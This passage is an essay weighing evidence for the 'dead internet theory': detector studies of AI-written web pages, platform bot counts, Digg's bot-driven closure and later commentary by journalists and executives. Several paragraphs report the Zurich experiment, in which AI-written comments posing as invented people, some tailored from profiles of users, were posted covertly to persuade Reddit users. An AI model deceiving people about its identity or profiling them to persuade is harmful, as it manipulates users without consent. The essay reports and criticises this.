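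The margin of error, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, looks too narrow. It covers the uncertainty within the model, but the model relies heavily on one detector because the other did hardly better than chance on web pages. In tests, the main detector caught only 36 percent of AI text in languages other than English. It seems safest to say that AI wrote or helped write between a tenth and a third of English-language pages by the summer of 2026, and that the share is rising.

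The growth rate of AI's share of web pages is also unclear. Visokay and colleagues find that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. Graphite finds that the share among new articles plateaued over much the same period. A steady share among new articles would still raise the share among all pages as new pages are added, but this effect should weaken over time. The acceleration suggests that AI is still spreading on pages that Graphite did not count, such as shop pages and small firms' websites.

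Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on poorly connected websites, meaning those that few other well-connected sites link to. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages on the most connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected. The poorly connected sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant, though the researchers did not accuse these particular sites of using AI. About 6 percent of pages on .gov and .edu sites had AI text.

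Most of these studies count AI-edited or AI-assisted writing as AI text, so a dog-walker's "About us" page can be included if a chatbot tidied it up. The detectors can't distinguish a person using AI from a script that publishes by itself. Their results therefore don't by themselves show displacement, which ought to mean that people have left or that nobody can find them any more. The studies also report shares, and the human share can fall without anyone writing less. If people write as much as they did in 2021 and machines add an equal amount, the human share halves.

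Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text makes the web feel more uniform, which was much of IlluminatiPirate's complaint. Websites that the detector flagged were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than the rest, and their tone was markedly more positive. But they found no significant evidence that individual writing styles were disappearing, although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed leaned towards believing this was happening. With only 33 months of data, they could easily have missed a modest effect. They attribute the growth of AI text largely to economic incentives "rather than coordinated intent", but they cite other research for this and did not test it.

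### Accounts

No outsider knows what share of social media accounts are bots. The platforms have the best evidence, such as login records and device data, but publish only summaries. For years before Elon Musk bought it, Twitter told investors that fewer than 5 percent of its daily users were false or spam accounts. Musk disputed this in 2022 while trying to get out of the purchase. Meta has usually put fake accounts at between 3 and 5 percent of Facebook's monthly users. Both companies sell advertising and want advertisers to believe that people see it. Counts of fake accounts also don't measure automation, since a person can run a fake account by hand and a bot can run under its owner's real name.

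People often cite two cases instead of a figure. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there over about four months. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Some of the AI-written comments came from a model that saw only the post. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

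According to the researchers' draft paper, comments based on personal details won deltas about 18 percent of the time, those based on the post alone about 17 percent, and those from the specially trained model 9 percent. Ordinary commenters won them about 3 percent of the time, but the comparison with humans is loose because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters. Profiling people, perhaps the most intrusive part of the experiment, seems to have made the comments barely more persuasive.

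The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The accounts had also used invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify the deception, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project. But the committee, whose advice wasn't binding, had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

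The experiment shows that machine-written comments can pass for human ones in a forum full of attentive, argumentative people. The researchers reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them. Users mistook AI comments for human ones, the reverse of the mistake in the *Bird Box* episode. But the experiment gives no estimate of how many other accounts are automated. The researchers posted these comments themselves, and a thousand comments is very few for a forum with millions of members.

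Digg is a better example for believers in the theory. The site rivaled Reddit in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian reopened it to the public in January 2026. In March, Digg closed the new site and laid off much of its staff. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that automated accounts had arrived within hours of the launch and that Digg had banned tens of thousands without bringing the problem under control. Digg relied on users' votes to rank links, and it couldn't rank them reliably if it couldn't trust the votes.

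Digg's account describes bots displacing people in a fairly literal sense, but only on one site. The company was also explaining its own failure, and Mezzell named another cause, the difficulty of drawing people away from established rivals. Digg did not publish the share of its accounts or votes that were automated. It was also an unusually attractive target for spammers, who had noticed that Google still ranked its old, well-known address highly, which made links posted there valuable. Their motive appears to have been money, as with the slop pages on Facebook. A new site with few human members can also fill up with bots much faster than a large one.

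### What people see

The displacement claim is about people's experience of the internet, and a page that nobody reads displaces very little. The most relevant number would therefore be the share of the posts, pages and videos people see that are made by machines, but nobody has measured that share well.

In a separate study, Graphite found that people had written 86 percent of the top Google results it checked and 82 percent of the articles that chatbots cited, according to Particle's *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. If AI writes half of new articles but only about a seventh of top results, search engines are filtering much of it out, or people don't link to it. Graphite suspects that AI articles also get fewer readers, but it has not measured readership. The lower share of AI text on well-connected sites supports this suspicion, although links are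 only a rough measure of readership.

There isn't even a partial answer for social media. Visokay and colleagues say their estimates don't cover social platforms, because Common Crawl can't get behind logins or into apps and detectors are unreliable on short texts. The free Pangram detector needs at least 50 words, and "i hate texting" tweets are far shorter. For a sound estimate, researchers would need to record the feeds of a representative group of users who agree to it, and be able to identify AI images and video as well as text. The platforms could produce an estimate more easily, since they know how often each post appears and to whom.

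Page surveys also miss the text that chatbots write on request, because each answer goes to one person and usually never becomes a public page. Bestvater and colleagues note that about half of American adults use chatbots and 24 percent use them every day. For daily users, these answers may be most of the AI text they read. Reading them could well take time away from reading what other people write, but users know that a machine is answering, whereas IlluminatiPirate's theory depends on people being fooled.

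## What Tiffany and others have said since ChatGPT

Tiffany does not appear to have discussed the dead internet theory in any article or interview since ChatGPT came out, so her judgement of it dates from 2021. Other writers and two technology executives with companies to promote have proposed revisions of the theory.

### Tiffany's later remarks

Tiffany's most relevant comments are in Nick Catucci's *My Internet*, a questionnaire for the newsletter Embedded. It is undated, but she mentions a baseball trade from July 2023, so it is probably from that summer. She said Twitter had got much worse since Elon Musk took over, and that Musk was a big factor but not the only one. She dated "the real beginning of the end" to 2020, when, she said, the most annoying people on both sides of the culture war had too much time to spend online and the rewards for saying irritating or obvious things became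 too great. She said that under Musk, the people who made her laugh had stopped appearing in her feed, and she had to search for them by name.

She doesn't mention bots in that answer, but this was a light interview about her own habits and nobody asked her about automation, so the omission isn't a retraction. As in 2021, when she argued that platforms encourage people to repeat themselves, she blames what the site rewards.

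Another of Tiffany's answers is relevant to the "i hate texting" tweets, though she doesn't make the connection. She had gone modestly viral with a story about a Taylor Swift concert, which a few people accused her of making up, though she denies it. She explained that Swift has over a billion fans, so even a hundredth of one percent of them could populate a medium-sized city. That would be 100,000 people, about twice as many as liked the most popular texting tweet.

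She also admitted to enjoying a piece of machine-written text. She had sworn never to read other people's screenshots of ChatGPT, but gave in when someone asked it for an Instagram caption marking ten years since being tortured in a shipping container. "The bot did great!" she said. A person had thought of the joke and everyone knew a machine had written the caption, so this was very different from the deception that IlluminatiPirate described.

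In 2026 Tiffany wrote about swapping her iPhone for a flip phone, and in May she discussed the switch on Galaxy Brain, an Atlantic podcast. The switch is weak evidence of her view on bots, because people might give up a smartphone even if humans wrote every post they saw. She had already told Embedded that reading, writing and thinking had felt harder since she began using social media all the time, and that she mostly stayed off TikTok for that reason.

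Tiffany's latest book, *The Housewives Underground*, is about people who distrusted an official story, but not about the internet. ReadingGroupGuides' *Kaitlyn Tiffany* describes it as the story of the women who debunked the Warren Report, the US government's account of John F. Kennedy's assassination. According to Embedded, those women brought new information to light, which IlluminatiPirate did not.

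### Did the theory come too soon?

In 2024 the British technology journalist Alex Hern argued that the theory had come too soon, when the posts that sounded robotic were still written by people. Robots now write posts that sound human. David Joyner, writing on his own website, also finds the timing remarkable, since the theory became popular in 2021, before ChatGPT and similar tools made fake content trivial to produce.

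The first half of Hern's contrast is close to Tiffany's argument, and it makes the timing less remarkable. If people had been posting formulaically for years because formulas did well, readers could sense that something was wrong without generative AI. The second half is also right, within limits, because a chatbot learns from text that people wrote, including formulaic posts.

"Too soon" is generous, though. IlluminatiPirate claimed that bots had already taken over, not that they would, and a false report doesn't become true because something similar happens later. Hern's revision supports only the displacement claim, and doesn't prove it. Programs that can pass for people make displacement possible, but showing that it has happened requires counting how many posters are programs.

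Joyner raises a different problem, that the line between a person's post and a bot's isn't always clear. A person may give a bot instructions but be so removed from what it does that it is scarcely acting for them. If a man tells an agent to "keep my account active" and goes on holiday for two weeks, it is hard to say whether he has posted anything.

### The zombie internet

Jason Koebler rejected the comparison of Facebook to a dead internet in 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Spam Isn’t the ‘Dead Internet’* (2024). He thinks Facebook is "something worse", a "zombie internet" where bots, people and "accounts that were once humans but aren't anymore" mix with little social connection between them. His reporting traced much of Facebook's slop to people trying to earn money.

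The difference matters for anyone trying to test the displacement claim. In a dead internet, bots talk to bots and no people are left. In Koebler's version people are still present, but a real grandmother may be replying to a hijacked account under a picture that a spammer generated, and none of the three is really talking to another. His version also fits his evidence better, since he found both profiles that appeared to be hijacked and people who seemed to be real carpenters arguing about a deck.

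Koebler can't say what share of Facebook is zombies. The site would count as a mix at either 5 percent or 60 percent, and the carpenters, at least, were having a conversation. He has had an account since 2005, but he says he now uses Facebook only to see which bizarre AI content is going viral and who is behind it. His feed therefore can't show what the site is like for someone who uses it to follow a football club.

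Koebler's argument is about partial displacement and the feeling of deadness. He finds no single organiser behind either. Even his definition of the theory doesn't include one. He describes it as the idea that large parts of the internet are bots talking to bots, filtered through recommendation algorithms.

### Altman and Ohanian

In September 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman posted on X that he had never taken the dead internet theory that seriously, but that there now seemed to be many accounts run by large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Built In, a technology news site, cites the post as a sign that the theory may not be entirely wrong.

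Altman's remark is weak evidence because he gave no number and described no method. OpenAI can see some of what its customers generate, so he could have offered more than an impression.

A few days later he posted that he had been reading enthusiastic Reddit comments about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had assumed they were all fake, even though he knew from the company's own figures that Codex was growing fast. He listed possible reasons for his reaction: real people had picked up the quirks of chatbot prose, heavy internet users tend to adopt similar opinions, platforms push everyone towards whatever gets engagement, and rival companies had run fake grassroots campaigns against OpenAI, which had made him sensitive to them. He added that there were probably some bots too.

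Most of that list would have fitted into Tiffany's essay. Altman had better information than almost any other reader of those comments and knew the enthusiasm was real, but it still felt fake to him. His second post, which describes that feeling, gives a good reason to distrust his first, which is about bots displacing people, since he may have been no better at recognising bots on X than he was on Reddit.

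Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit, was blunter the following month. Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, reports that he blamed bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". Of these, only bots in the ordinary sense would displace people. LinkedIn users mostly post under their own names to impress employers and clients, and someone who has a chatbot write a post is still using the internet. A reader may well find the post lifeless, but that is a complaint about how people write.

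Both men had a commercial interest in the idea. Altman co-founded the company behind World, a project that scans people's irises to certify that they are human. Demand for that should rise as people become less sure who they are talking to. His company OpenAI also sells the models that run some of the accounts he was complaining about, and later that month it launched Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos. Ohanian was preparing to reopen Digg with Kevin Rose, and the site would look more attractive if older community sites were full of bots.

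When Digg closed in March 2026, its chief executive blamed automated accounts, which suggests that Ohanian's worry had some basis, even though he had a commercial interest in raising it. Neither Ohanian nor Altman suggested that a government was behind the automated accounts.

### The theory without the plot

Several writers now keep the theory's claim that machine-made content is replacing human content but drop the alleged conspiracy. The computer scientist Hal Berghel defended such a version, which he called "leaner", in 2026. Fast Company Middle East considers the replacement increasingly plausible because AI can fabricate images, videos and whole news articles, which older bots could not. But it considers a joint plan unworkable, since tens or even hundreds of thousands of people would have to keep it secret.

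The point about secrecy is reasonable but weaker than it used to be, because automation lets a few people do the work of many. A covert campaign that once needed an office full of paid commenters may now need a handful of staff. But replacing most of what everyone reads, as in the full theory, would still take a great many people. Competing platforms, AI companies and governments would all have to take part, and their employees constantly leak to reporters about much smaller matters.

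Schultz (2025) makes a more philosophical objection in *No Ghosts in the Machine*. Believers can dismiss any evidence found online as a product of the dead internet, so online facts can't refute them. But IlluminatiPirate's evidence, threads and replies that seemed to repeat, also came from the internet, so if everything online is compromised, that evidence is too. Some evidence also exists offline. A pollster can telephone people and ask what they posted last week, and a court can order a company to hand over its records.

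The leaner version avoids Schultz's objection because it doesn't involve anyone faking the evidence. It can also be true to varying degrees, which makes it more sensible but harder to pin down. Hardly anyone disputes that there is more machine-made content than there was in 2021, and if that is the whole theory, it is true but not very interesting. Nobody has yet produced evidence for the stronger claim that machines write most of what people read and run most of the accounts they meet. Writers who defend the leaner version should say how much automation they mean.

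The meaning of the phrase has also changed. In 2021, "dead internet theory" named a conspiracy theory, though Tiffany gave a short definition that left out the plotters. By 2026, a journalist could use it to mean little more than the spread of AI content. In November, Engadget published *What is the 'Dead Internet Theory' and should humanity be worried?* (Paul, 2026). Its summary describes AI-generated content taking over the internet and raises the question of whether people will still be able to connect meaningfully, but doesn't mention a government.

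This drift causes confusion. People who say in 2026 that the theory "turned out to be true" generally mean that there is a lot of slop online, but someone who remembers the Agora Road thread may think they are endorsing the claim of a worldwide government plot. Evidence of slop can then make the conspiracy claim seem more credible.

### Who copies whom

Not everyone accepts even the leaner version of the theory. Built In maintains that what people experience online still comes largely from human creativity and conversation, at least for now. A related argument is that bots still follow human influencers. People invent the jokes, formats and opinions, and automated accounts copy whatever has already done well, so the bots depend on people being active online.

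The slop trade, with its recycled captions, mostly bears this out. Even Shrimp Jesus needed Jesus.

The argument shows that people remain the source of what circulates, but AI copies can still displace much of their work. If a woodcarver posts a photograph and 200 pages post AI-generated carvings with the same caption, the original may get lost among the copies. People are also now copying AI, if Altman is right that they have begun to write like chatbots.

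### Losing control, or leaving

Tiffany's colleague Charlie Warzel focuses more on how the uncertainty affects people than on who is posting. In The Atlantic's *AI Is Causing a Crisis of Agency* (2026), he argues that people are taking a more passive role in work, education, art and culture, and that much of the anger and paranoia about AI comes from a sense of losing control. He cites layoffs at Meta, programmers who fear that their coding tools are eroding their skills, and Google's plan to offer agents that scan the web for users instead of returning a list of links.

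His most relevant example is a literary scandal. The magazine Granta published "The Serpent in the Grove", which had won a Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and readers pointed out what they took for signs of chatbot prose. Soon people were running passages by two other winners through AI detectors. The Commonwealth Foundation first said that none of its winners had used AI, then said it was taking another look. Readers who might once have debated the quality of the stories were debating whether a person had written them.

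Warzel begins with Max Read's "Inversion", which he now finds "almost quaint". Warzel says bots outnumbered humans by 2018, which is more than Read claimed. His argument doesn't depend on this number, because it is about the feeling and what follows from it. He calls the AI boom a societal experiment "foisted on us by Silicon Valley". This sounds a little like the coordination claim, but AI companies advertise what they are doing and compete to do it first.

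The essay's weakness is that it groups different problems together. A programmer who worries about getting rusty and a reader who suspects that AI wrote a short story may both feel a loss of control, but a reliable way to identify human authors would help only the reader.

Kyle Chayka of The New Yorker, quoted in Culpepper's Nieman Lab article *The death knell of digital search* (2026), expects an internet "both generated and traversed by bots", on which it will no longer matter how annoying people find it to search for information. His forecast combines content and traffic, which researchers measure separately. Machines would replace people as both the writers and the readers of web pages, though they would presumably report what they read to somebody.

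Ryan Broderick doubts that people would put up with an internet made by bots. In *An AI-generated internet is boring actually*, the December 2 issue of his newsletter Garbage Day (Broderick, 2026), he imagines a feed in which bots have made all the videos, news reports and posts, and even the other users are artificial. He can't see why anyone would want it. He argues that what people share reflects what they care about, and that the exchange between the person who posts and the person who looks means something, so without the poster there is no social value left. If it gets bad enough, he thinks, "people will just stop logging on".

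He is also sceptical of the figures. He grants that bot traffic overtook human traffic in 2026 and says that AI now writes more words online than people do, though the Graphite research he links to counted articles, not words. But he wonders whether such numbers partly measure how inefficient AI is. That seems plausible for traffic, because an agent may fetch a dozen pages to answer a question that a person would answer by opening two. He adds that, according to The New York Times, shoppers barely used AI agents on Black Friday, although investors are already promoting an economy in which businesses sell to agents.

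Broderick's own experience is a problem for his prediction. In 2024 he kept seeing short clips of podcasters such as Joe Rogan in his feeds and assumed that fans were sharing them, a belief he now calls "truly insane". Emilia Winter Rowland, who runs new media for New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, claims that the American right spent hundreds of millions of dollars distributing clips. If she is right, the distribution was organised, paid for and political, which makes it closer to the coordination claim than most AI slop is. It also didn't require AI, and it was the work of one side competing with another in an election campaign.

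Broderick says people felt cheated after 2016, when they realised that political operatives had probably planted many of the memes they saw, and again in 2026 over the clips. They kept using the sites in between, and so did he. A feed will probably fill up with fake content gradually, leaving enough real friends and jokes to keep people checking, though an internet with no people on it might be different. Tiffany told Embedded in 2023 that Twitter had become "basically useless" and that she would not leave until it shut down completely. "It's habit," she said. "It's sense memory. It's compulsion."
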